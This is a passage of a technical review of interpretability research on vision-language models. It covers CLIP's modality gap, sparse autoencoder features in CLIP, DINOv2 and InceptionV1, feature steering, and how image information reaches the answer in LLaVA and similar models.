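SpLiCE would work poorly if it used CLIP's vectors as they are, because image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions of the common space. One measure of this modality gap is the difference between the two averages,

Δ = average of Iᵢ − average of Tᵢ,

after scaling every vector to length 1. Another is to compare similarities. Bhalla and colleagues found that pairs of images, and pairs of captions, mostly had clearly positive cosine similarities, while those between images and captions were closer to zero. They describe the two groups as two cones.

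CLIP's loss allows such a gap, because it only compares true pairs with false ones. Consider four vectors:

| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
| Cat | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

The third number depends only on whether the input is an image or a text, and Δ is (0, 0, 1.6). The dog image has a similarity of −0.28 with its own caption and 0.64 with the cat image. It still gets the right caption, because its similarity with the cat caption is even lower, at −0.64.

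The example also shows why the scale factor in CLIP's score (the reciprocal of the temperature) matters. With a scale of 1, the dog image's probability for the right caption is 0.59. Closing the gap by removing the third number and rescaling the vectors to length 1 would raise this to 0.73, so training favors closing it. With a scale of 100, the probability is almost exactly 1 with or without the gap, so closing it would bring practically no improvement.

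Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), Liang and colleagues, who first identified it in 2022, proposed that it exists before training and that the contrastive loss preserves it. In their account, an encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders produce different cones. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the claim about the loss. With some mismatched pairs in the data and a low temperature, moving the two groups of embeddings towards each other increased the loss, so the gap appears to be a local minimum.

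The same review describes experiments in which neither the starting conditions nor the difference between kinds of data explained the gap. These results favour the view, which Fahim and colleagues defended in 2024, that the contrastive loss produces a gap by itself. Yaras and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training process. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) describes an analysis of this kind that identified mismatched pairs and the learnable temperature as the main causes.

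A third explanation, proposed by Schrodi and colleagues in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2025), is that the gap arises because captions contain less information than images. The caption "A dog in the park" leaves out the breed, the weather and the people in the background, so the text encoder lacks details that are available to the image encoder. The explanations may overlap, since vague captions could also produce some of the poorly matched pairs in the second explanation. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the starting weights, the temperature and the detail of the captions one at a time. The 2026 review concludes that a mechanistic understanding of how the gap arises is still missing.

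Whether closing the gap helps depends on the task. In the dog and cat example, the gap does no harm when CLIP chooses between captions for an image. But it would ruin a search for "dog" across both images and texts, because the cat caption would rank above the dog image. Simple repairs after training shift all the image vectors or all the text vectors by a constant, or delete the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites work finding that both repairs could make performance worse.

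Changes during training have had better results. One study that added a penalty for the gap reported higher zero-shot accuracy. The analysis described in *ViCLIP-OT* found that a smaller gap mainly helped retrieval between images and texts, while classification accuracy depended more on how evenly the vectors spread over the space. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise concludes that neither the gap's effect nor its remedy is the same for every task.

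Correcting the gap clearly helps when describing images with words. SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from each image and the average concept vector from each word. In the example, this would make the dog image and the dog caption identical. Without this step, Bhalla and colleagues got lower classification accuracy, poorer reconstructions, and words that matched human captions less well.

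## Polysemantic neurons and sparse dictionaries, from InceptionV1 to CLIP

SpLiCE can describe an image only with words that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations, so it can find features that nobody thought to list. Researchers first saw the need for such a tool in InceptionV1, where neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to both cats and cars.

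The visualizations of 4e:55 show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues found nothing that cats and cars had in common, so the neuron probably isn't detecting a subtle property they share. The network also seems to have learned to separate cars from animals, because it has a clean car detector in mixed4c before the next layer mixes cars with dogs.

Spreading a feature across several neurons probably saves space. A layer with n neurons can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. However, the evidence for this comes from reading the weights in one circuit, and Olah and colleagues didn't test whether a dedicated car neuron would have had any drawback for the network.

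The mixing was a serious obstacle to circuit analysis. Suppose neuron P fires for dogs and cars, neuron Q fires for cars and birds, and a later neuron has a weight of +1 from P and −1 from Q. The two inputs cancel for cars, so the later neuron responds to dogs, but nobody could tell this from the weight from P alone. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, which SAEs attempt to do, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

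### What the settings trade

An SAE computes the strengths of its features as f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). Its loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, adds an L1 penalty on the strengths to the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. Raising λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. It also lowers the strengths of features that are present. If one direction of length 1 would rebuild x exactly at strength s, the loss at strength f is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the minimum is at f = 1.8 instead of 2.

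A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each input. This avoids the shrinkage and fixes the number of active features exactly, but an image of a blank wall then gets as many features as one of a crowded street. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch, so the street can have more features than the wall. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared five dictionary methods on CLIP and three similar models. BatchTopK gave the best reconstructions for a given number of active features, by a small margin.

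Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, have to reconstruct x several times, first with a small group of features and then with larger and larger groups that contain it. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂₁:ₘ‖,

where x̂₁:ₘ uses only the first m features. The first group has to do a decent job alone, which favours general features there and leaves the details to later groups.

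Reconstruction quality is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP and got an R² of 31.3% with one active feature, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. The nested loss lowered R² by 2 or 3 percentage points compared with plain BatchTopK. They chose 20 active features, so the dictionary they interpreted missed a third of the variation.

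### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton used the L1 version on InceptionV1's first five layers. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations, because most positions are background and produce small ones. She trained each SAE on 5 billion activations. For the first layer, the dictionary had twice as many directions as the layer has neurons. The ratio was four for the next two layers and eight for mixed3a and mixed3b, where she used one branch of each layer.

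The best evidence comes from the curve detectors, because the Circuits group had already measured which orientations these neurons miss. Gorton tested the SAE's features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. The SAE was not trained to look for curves or angles, so these features seem unlikely to be artifacts of the method.

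Gorton also looked at neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. Its three main features were a detector for each curve and a third that, like the neuron, responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

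The sparsity penalty could explain this. Suppose the SAE rebuilds a left-hand curve from the double-curve direction at strength 3 and a second direction, at right angles to it, at strength 4. The strengths add up to 7, and the penalty grows with their sum. A single direction pointing at the left-hand curve needs a strength of only 5, so a higher λ favours it. But the same arithmetic applies to any two things that usually occur together. If beaks and feathers nearly always appeared at the same position, a high λ would favour a single bird feature, even if the network represented them separately. The double curve disappears, as superposition predicts, but this doesn't prove that the two single curves are the network's own features.

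Other neurons split similarly. Neuron 3b:376 responds to object boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, and the SAE separated it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both at the same orientation. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples rather than a systematic count. She checked photographs from each feature's whole activation range, not just those that activated it most, but she didn't remove any features to see what changed.

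### Suppressing a feature

That omission matters because similar-looking photographs show only what tends to appear when a feature is active. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also makes this point. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) therefore built their method around interventions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on patch tokens from layer 11 of 12 in a CLIP ViT-B/16 and in a DINOv2 of similar size.

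Since x̂ is never exactly x, putting the reconstruction into the model would change its output before anyone had edited anything. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by adding the error back: x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂), where x̂′ is the reconstruction after the edit. If they change only the strength of feature i, whose direction is dᵢ, from fᵢ to fᵢ′, everything else cancels:

x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ.

The edit shifts the activations along one direction and leaves in place whatever the SAE didn't capture. That can include part of the concept, so if suppressing a feature has no effect, it doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

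In one test, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's output identified a bird as a blue jay. Suppressing a feature for blue feathers changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In a test with DINOv2, a linear classifier labeled each patch of a beach scene. Suppressing a sand feature in every patch changed the sand's label to "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly changed the labels elsewhere. In another scene, suppressing a car feature removed the labels for the cars and a van.

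These are sensible errors that random damage would be unlikely to cause. But they are individual examples, not a success rate over many images, and the researchers chose λ by looking at which features seemed good. The dᵢ in the formula could also be any direction, including one from an ordinary probe trained on birds with and without blue feathers, so an SAE has to compete with such probes. The SAE's advantage is that nobody has to think of blue feathers or label photographs beforehand. Stevens and colleagues didn't test whether its directions also give better edits than a probe's.

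They also used the dictionaries to compare the two models. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to crashed cars and planes in both photographs and cartoons, while DINOv2 seemed to have only separate features for things like crumpled metal. The Brazilian feature is consistent with the region neurons that Goh and colleagues had found in CLIP, and captions could plausibly teach both categories. The evidence that DINOv2 lacks these concepts is weaker, because a dictionary of 24,576 features can miss concepts that the model represents.

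### Are the features clearer than neurons?

Pach and colleagues defined a monosemanticity score to measure how clearly a unit stands for one thing. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, computed with DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. To check it, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores were far apart and 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

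They trained SAEs on the class token at several depths of CLIP ViT-L, with dictionaries from 1 to 64 times as wide as the layer. The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while no original neuron scored above 0.01. Even with a dictionary no wider than the layer, about 90% of the SAE features scored higher than the original neurons, so extra width can't fully explain the improvement.

This comparison favors SAE features, so it is not decisive. The "neurons" are mostly coordinates of the residual stream, which were never good candidates for meaningful units. The score also first rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1. This gives a coordinate with positive and negative values a moderate activation on nearly every image, so unrelated images dominate its average. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so sparsity alone explains some of the gap, whatever the features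 mean. A feature in a very wide dictionary could also score close to 1 by firing only on a few near-duplicate images. Beyond a width of four times the layer, the typical feature's score fell, while the best feature's score continued to approach 1.

A tougher baseline would be an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Photographs already contain a lot of structure, and even random filters respond differently to grass and sky. An SAE on such a network might well find features whose top images look alike, even though the network had learned no concepts. Only a clear advantage over this baseline would show that high scores reflect training. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concerns how interpretable vision SAEs are, and it cites work on whether SAEs beat random baselines and on scoring them against human concept labels.

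### Steering CLIP and LLaVA

Researchers might also judge a feature by its effect on the model's output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. In their L1 versions, a patch token typically had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. These counts depend on the L1 penalty weight λ, so the difference between images and text may partly reflect how λ was set. Either way, 300 to 700 features make a long description of a token that consists of 768 numbers.

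They measured steering by setting one feature to a high value in all patches and recording how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. The score is the sum of the squared changes, so it is higher when the change is concentrated in a few words. If the feature moves all the probability to n words in equal shares, the score is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.10, roughly the score for ten equally favoured words. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". A high score doesn't guarantee a single meaning, because a feature that favours "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same as one that equally favours two kinds of carrot.

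Joseph and colleagues also report that features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and neurons to about 50. They tested a quarter of each, about 12,000 features but only 192 neurons, so the neurons gave access to more words per unit tested. The SAE's advantage comes from its size. That is useful for someone who needs a feature for a particular concept, but it isn't evidence that the typical feature is more precise than the typical neuron.

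Removing features modestly improved CLIP's accuracy on the groups it classified worst. In a set of celebrity portraits, CLIP was worst at classifying the gender of one group, partly because it associates hair colour with gender. Joseph and colleagues removed the features that were more active for blond people, and accuracy on that group rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers. These percentages fit a group of 180 photographs, which would make the gain six photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. Removing neurons chosen in the same way did little in either test. Gandelsman and colleagues had gained far more on Waterbirds by ablating whole attention heads, though in a larger CLIP model.

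The defence against typographic attacks worked better. Removing 495 features from the last layer raised accuracy on attacked photographs in three benchmarks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token for the text encoder, reached 73%, 66% and 83%. The SAE alone beat it only on the second benchmark, by one percentage point, but the two methods together matched or beat either one alone on all three. The researchers chose the features by comparing average activations with and without added text. The difference between those averages is also a direction, and removing it would have been a natural test of whether the SAE was needed.

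Pach and colleagues steered the vision-language model LLaVA by inserting an SAE between its CLIP image encoder and its language model, then setting one feature to a chosen value in every image token. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a pencil feature, the poem first mentioned pencils and then was entirely about them. As they lowered a knife feature for an image of knives and strawberries, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils, then left them out but still described the strawberries.

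They also measured this over many features by asking for a one-word description and comparing the word with the images that most activate the steered feature. With the white image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between random and correct pairs. This is solid evidence that the features affect the answer, but weaker evidence of how LLaVA uses them on real photographs, because hardly any photograph would give a feature a large value in every patch.

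### Features for only one modality

CLIP puts images and captions in one space, so one might expect a dog feature that fires for both. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on the final vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 for 600,000 images and captions, and calculated for each feature

(average strength on images) / (average strength on images + average strength on text).

Most values were close to 0 or 1. Giving more weight to features with a higher average strength made the pattern even stronger.

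The modality gap explains some of this, because a few strong features separate images from text. But many other features fire mostly for one modality even though their directions barely distinguish the two, which Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute to the SAE's selection step. Suppose an SAE keeps only the strongest feature for each input. Before selection, a dog feature has a value of 0.5 on a dog photograph and 0.4 on the matching caption, but a text feature has a value of 0.45 on the caption. The dog feature then fires for the photograph but not the caption, despite its similar values on both. So a list of active features can make the two modalities look more separate than the features' directions do.

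To find the connections that selection hides, they multiply how often an image feature and a text feature are both active on matching image-text pairs by the cosine similarity of their directions. For instance, a feature for pictures of surfboards connects to a cluster of related descriptions. Separate features could plausibly support matching this way, but the researchers didn't test whether removing a connected pair makes matching worse.

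### Dictionaries that change between runs

If the features are properties of the model, retraining the SAE should recover them. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors, each with 4,096 features and different random starting weights. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched the directions as closely as possible. The cosine similarity between matched directions averaged 0.16, so most directions had no close counterpart.

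However, most of those directions hardly matter for the reconstruction. About 99% of the total strength came from 512 features, and their average similarity was 0.92. The strongest features also changed little when the mixture of training data shifted from five images per caption to five captions per image. The unstable remainder includes coherent but rare features, such as one for yaks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an SAE to find something unusual in a model, because another run may miss those features.

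*Archetypal SAE* (2025) makes dictionaries more reproducible by restricting their directions. A normal SAE can place a direction anywhere, whereas an archetypal SAE requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They summarised the activations from 1.4 million images as 128,000 typical points and built all 32,000 directions as weighted averages of these points. With eight active features per token, the reconstruction had an R² above 88%. A reproducible dictionary can still be incorrect, because a constraint that is wrong about the model would produce the same error every time.

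### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2 for three tasks and calculated which features contributed most. In a linear classifier, a feature's average contribution is its average strength times the weight on its direction. For outlining objects, the top 50 features all fired along edges and contours. For estimating depth, the main groups responded to perspective lines, to shadows, and to sudden changes between fine and coarse texture. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1. Hundreds of features fired only on the registers and seemed to represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur.

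In classification, one of the three most important features for several classes, such as rabbits, fired almost everywhere except on the object itself. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the feature stopped firing on the background, so it was not simply a background detector. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a learned negation, meaning that the picture contains a rabbit but this patch does not.

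The masking shows that the feature depends on the rabbit, which a map of its activity would not have shown. It does not establish that the feature represents "negation", because Shi and colleagues had found that information about the object spreads into background tokens, and a feature that picks up this spread would pass the same test. Distinguishing the two explanations would require suppressing the feature inside DINOv2 and checking whether the model loses information about the rabbit's location or only about its presence.

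### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a feature is a direction and that moving further along it means more of the feature. Some features in DINOv2's dictionary fit this assumption badly. A few encode a token's position and are active on nearly every image, so they aren't sparse. Others come in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, probably because an SAE's feature activations can't be negative, so representing both ends of an axis takes two entries.

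Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of mixtures. One mixture might place it among animals (mostly rabbit, a little cat), another among colours and a third among textures:

x = Σ_g Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ, with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1 within each group g.

The vectors aⱼ are the extreme cases, called archetypes. One reason to expect this form is that each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs.

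The difference shows in steering. Suppose "rabbit" is the point (1, 0), "cat" is (0, 1), and a token lies at (0.75, 0.25). Moving the token towards "rabbit" makes it more rabbit-like until it reaches (1, 0). Beyond that point, it enters a region where the model never puts tokens. This might explain why strong steering often goes wrong. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, reports that steering the image generator UnCLIP with ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisy images.

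Fel and colleagues' evidence is preliminary, as they say themselves. Ten archetypes per image could reconstruct the tokens at least as well as the SAE, but each image gets its own ten, while the SAE must use one dictionary for all images. They also found that a straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, but this would be true of almost any curved arrangement. For comparison, *Structuring Sparsity* recovered the orientations of curve detectors as one connected region, which counts against a list of separate directions. But that region isn't a mixture of extremes either, because orientation is circular and the average of two opposite curves isn't a curve.

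Even if the proposal is right, researchers can't tell from one layer's activations alone which mixtures produced them. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also the sum of two triangles, and no set of points from the hexagon is enough to distinguish the two. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would also have to use the attention weights and earlier layers.

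## How a language model uses an image

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a bedroom and asks whether the door is made of wood or metal. The language model receives 576 image tokens from the encoder and projector, followed by the tokens of the question, and produces its answer from the final state of the last token. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the image tokens, which come before the question, are the same whatever the user asks. Information about the door's material has to travel from the image tokens to the last position by attention, either directly or through the tokens in between.

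### What the image tokens contain

Information about an object, such as a door, may be in the tokens for the patches it occupies or elsewhere, because vision transformers store information about the whole image in background tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token and counting how often a correct answer became wrong. Each photograph had one small object that the model could identify, but not when noise covered it. This excluded photographs in which the model could identify the object from its surroundings.

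| Tokens replaced (average number) | Object missing from description | "Is there a …?" answered wrongly | Specific question answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and next to it (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Largest estimated contribution (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually high norm (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The tokens on and around the object mattered more than a slightly larger number of tokens chosen by a gradient-based estimate of contribution. The language model therefore gets most of its information about a small object from the area of the image where the object is. Replacing the high-norm tokens had little effect, but there were only about three per image, and replacing the five tokens whose estimated contributions were largest had about as little effect. The percentages in the first two columns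 are consistent with a sample of only about 40 images, although 4,318 passed the filter. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results.

At the input, the image tokens don't correspond to any words. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens in later layers to see which word scored highest. In 170 photographs with large objects, that word named the object for an average of 23.7% of the tokens on it at the best layer, around layer 26 of 33. Other tokens decoded to more specific words, such as fragments of "diamond" for the pattern on a sweater. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens on a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers of LLaVA, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

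Image tokens can be decoded into words, which is surprising because LLaVA's training never required it to predict a word at an image position. But a decoded word doesn't prove that the model uses it. In a photograph of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers that may have referred to how many apples there were. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared.

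Early layers may seem to lack readable words only because of the lens, which uses the model's output matrix. That matrix fits the format of the last layers, and early layers may use another format even for text. *LatentLens* (2026) instead looks for the text representations most similar to an image token. For a patch of a church tower, it found accurate matches at every layer, such as "large tower with clocks". The similarity usually increased with depth, so the results of both methods suggest that image tokens become more like text, but they differ on how early the resemblance becomes meaningful.

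### Which layers move the information

To find the route from the image to the answer, researchers block attention between two groups of tokens. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. In Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the main experiment blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. It measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer,

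change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁,

where p₁ is the probability before blocking and p₂ the probability after. There were six types of question, including ones about materials and positions, and the analysis used only questions that the model answered correctly.

Stopping the last position from attending to the image tokens had little effect. Stopping it from attending to the question tokens in the middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to about 30% for questions like the one about the door. So most of the image information seemed to reach the last position through the question tokens. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the question tokens from attending to the image tokens, the probability fell by about 60% around layers 0 to 4, with a separate drop of about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types.

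They then separated the patches showing objects named in the question from the other patches. The other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the patches showing named objects accounted for most of the later one. In the bedroom example, this suggests that general information about the room reaches the question tokens first, details of the door follow around layer 10, and the combined information then moves to the last position.

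At that position, the logit lens shows the answer first appearing in lowercase, as "wood", around the middle of the network. The probability of "wood" later falls to almost zero as "Wood" replaces it. The model seems to determine the content of the answer before its capitalization.

The early stage is less certain than the later ones. A block of nine layers centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, so the method can't place the boundary precisely. Setting attention weights to zero may also damage the model in ways that have little to do with the missing information. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that every model tested kept more than 90% of its average performance when the image features were removed from the first six layers. This is compatible with the attention result, since an answer can become less probable and remain the most probable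 one, but it makes it unlikely that a model needs the early transfer to answer correctly. The paper also reports that in LLaVA, the text tokens draw on the image tokens while the image tokens are still developing, whereas LLaVA-OneVision first processes the image separately for several layers.

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) also found that the tokens of the user's request store information about the whole image. The model still wrote fairly descriptive answers when the words it generated could not access the image tokens directly. The middle quarter of the layers mattered most. Fine details came directly from image tokens at the corresponding location.

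Neo and colleagues also found evidence of a direct route. LLaVA-1.5 kept 82% of its performance when they blocked the last position from attending to the object and its surroundings in layers 15 to 24, and 67% when they blocked this in every layer. Some of the information must have taken another route.

### Many attention heads, and a disagreement about where they write

Blocking whole layers doesn't show which attention heads carry the information. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, first tried removing one head's access to the image at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score in 80% of cases. They therefore cut off random groups of heads and fitted

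predicted score = b + Σₕ θₕxₕ,

where xₕ is 1 if head h has access to the image and 0 if it doesn't, and θₕ is the head's estimated contribution.

Suppose a model scores 1 on a question if it has at least one of two heads, and 0 if it has neither. Removing one head leaves the score at 1, so each head looks useless when only it is removed. Averaged over the four combinations of keeping or removing each head, the score is 1 with the first head and 0.5 without it, so the first head's contribution is 0.5, and the second head's is the same.

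This simple formula explained more than 77% of the variation in the score in all ten models. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Their contributions had no significant correlation with how much they attended to the image, so an attention map is a poor guide to which heads matter. The pattern of contributions in LLaVA-1.5-7B hardly changed across nine other wordings of the question and was consistent across photographs, sketches and clip art. Similar objects tended to involve similar heads.

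Kim and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about which text tokens receive the image information. In Kim's experiments, it went mainly to the final token and the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. When image information could reach only these tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of its score. The question tokens received no significant image information.

The difference may arise because Kim and colleagues always asked for the main object in the image, a question with no word like "door" to which details could attach. They also measured the destinations after keeping only the most important heads, which could have removed weaker routes through the question. Testing both kinds of question with the same method would help settle this. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) supports the route through the question. It examines Qwen2.5-Omni, which also accepts video and sound.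 Blocking these inputs from the question tokens caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking them from the last position had almost no effect.

### A narrow gate in models trained on both from the start

LLaVA starts from a trained language model. Chameleon and Emu3 were instead trained from scratch on images and text together, and they can generate both. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) finds that such models pass much of the image's content through a single token, the one that marks the end of the image. The table gives scores for answering questions about images and for writing captions. Higher is better, but scores on the two tasks are not comparable.

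| Model | Test | No blocking | Text blocked from end-of-image token | Text blocked from image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Removing the marker token reduced Chameleon's performance more than removing all the ordinary image tokens. Emu3's answers to questions, by contrast, depended more on the image tokens than on the marker.

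Serra and colleagues also copied the marker's state from a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of another. The first animal became more probable than the second in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same change had no effect in LLaVA. The results for Chameleon and Emu3 are strong evidence that the marker carries the animal's identity in those models. Attention weights alone would not have established this, because in Chameleon's middle and later layers, the last ordinary image token got most of the text's attention but contained almost no information about the animal.

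Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA in several ways that could explain the gate. They generate images, they trained on both images and text from the start, and their image tokens encode local detail instead of CLIP-like meanings. Generating images isn't enough to cause the gate, because Janus and VILA-U, which both began with a pretrained language model, also generate images but spread the information over many tokens. The gate is also avoidable. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model while blocking the text from attending to the marker, the model learned to send the information through other tokens and recovered most of its performance.

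### Why an image can be harder than the same facts in text

VLMs are often more accurate when given a text description than when given the corresponding picture. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3, using five tasks that exist in both forms. In the arithmetic task, for example, the model got a sum such as "56 + 14" either as text or as a picture of the written sum. The other tasks involved counting, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

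For each task and form, they looked for a circuit of attention heads and MLP neurons. They took pairs of prompts with different answers and defined L as the score for the first prompt's answer minus the score for the second's. If a component has activation a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, its estimated importance is

| (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a |,

with the gradient averaged over five points between the two inputs. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance, measured by

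F = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none).

L_circuit comes from a run in which every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the second prompt, and L_none comes from a run in which all components do. If L is 4 for the full model, 3.2 for the circuit and −1 when every activation is replaced, then F is (3.2 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.84.

The image and text circuits overlapped by an average of 18%, on a scale where 0% is the overlap between random circuits and 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was almost zero at the tokens holding the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the question tokens and 38% at the last position. These low figures need some caution, because a random baseline doesn't show how much two image circuits or two text circuits would overlap. Żukowska and colleagues found that even circuits for one image class changed between samples of photographs.

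Swapping parts between the circuits is a better test of whether they do different things. Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question-processing parts of the image and text circuits, and then the parts that produce the answer. Both swaps caused little loss in performance, so different components can do the same job. When they swapped the parts that process the image or its text equivalent, performance fell to the level of random components. This last swap was cruder, because no image patch corresponds to a particular word and the components had to run at every position.

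The image tokens became more similar to the equivalent text mostly in later layers, after the question tokens had already taken information from them. To test whether this delay mattered, the researchers ran the model once, saved the image tokens' states from later layers, and put them into earlier layers in a second run. This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains were uneven, and Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on judging mood made up about a quarter of the total across all models and tasks.

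Back-patching also gives the image tokens more processing, which could help whether or not they become more like text. Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched text prompts, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but accuracy on text was already higher and so had less room to improve.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) traced how image tokens come to resemble text by connecting CLIP to the language model Gemma 2 and training only the linear projector between them. Because the language model's weights never changed, the study could use sparse autoencoders that others had trained on Gemma's text activations. In early layers, these autoencoders reconstructed image tokens poorly and used many features. Around layer 18 of 26, the error and the number of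 active features fell, and the descriptions of the strongest features began to match the picture.

LatentLens finds image tokens readable even in early layers, which seems to contradict this, but the two methods have different standards. A nearest match only requires one piece of text to be more similar to the image token than the others are, while an autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole vector. Image tokens also tend to have larger norms than text tokens, which alone could raise the reconstruction error. An ordinary VLM, whose language model is also trained, might learn to align image and text representations in earlier layers.

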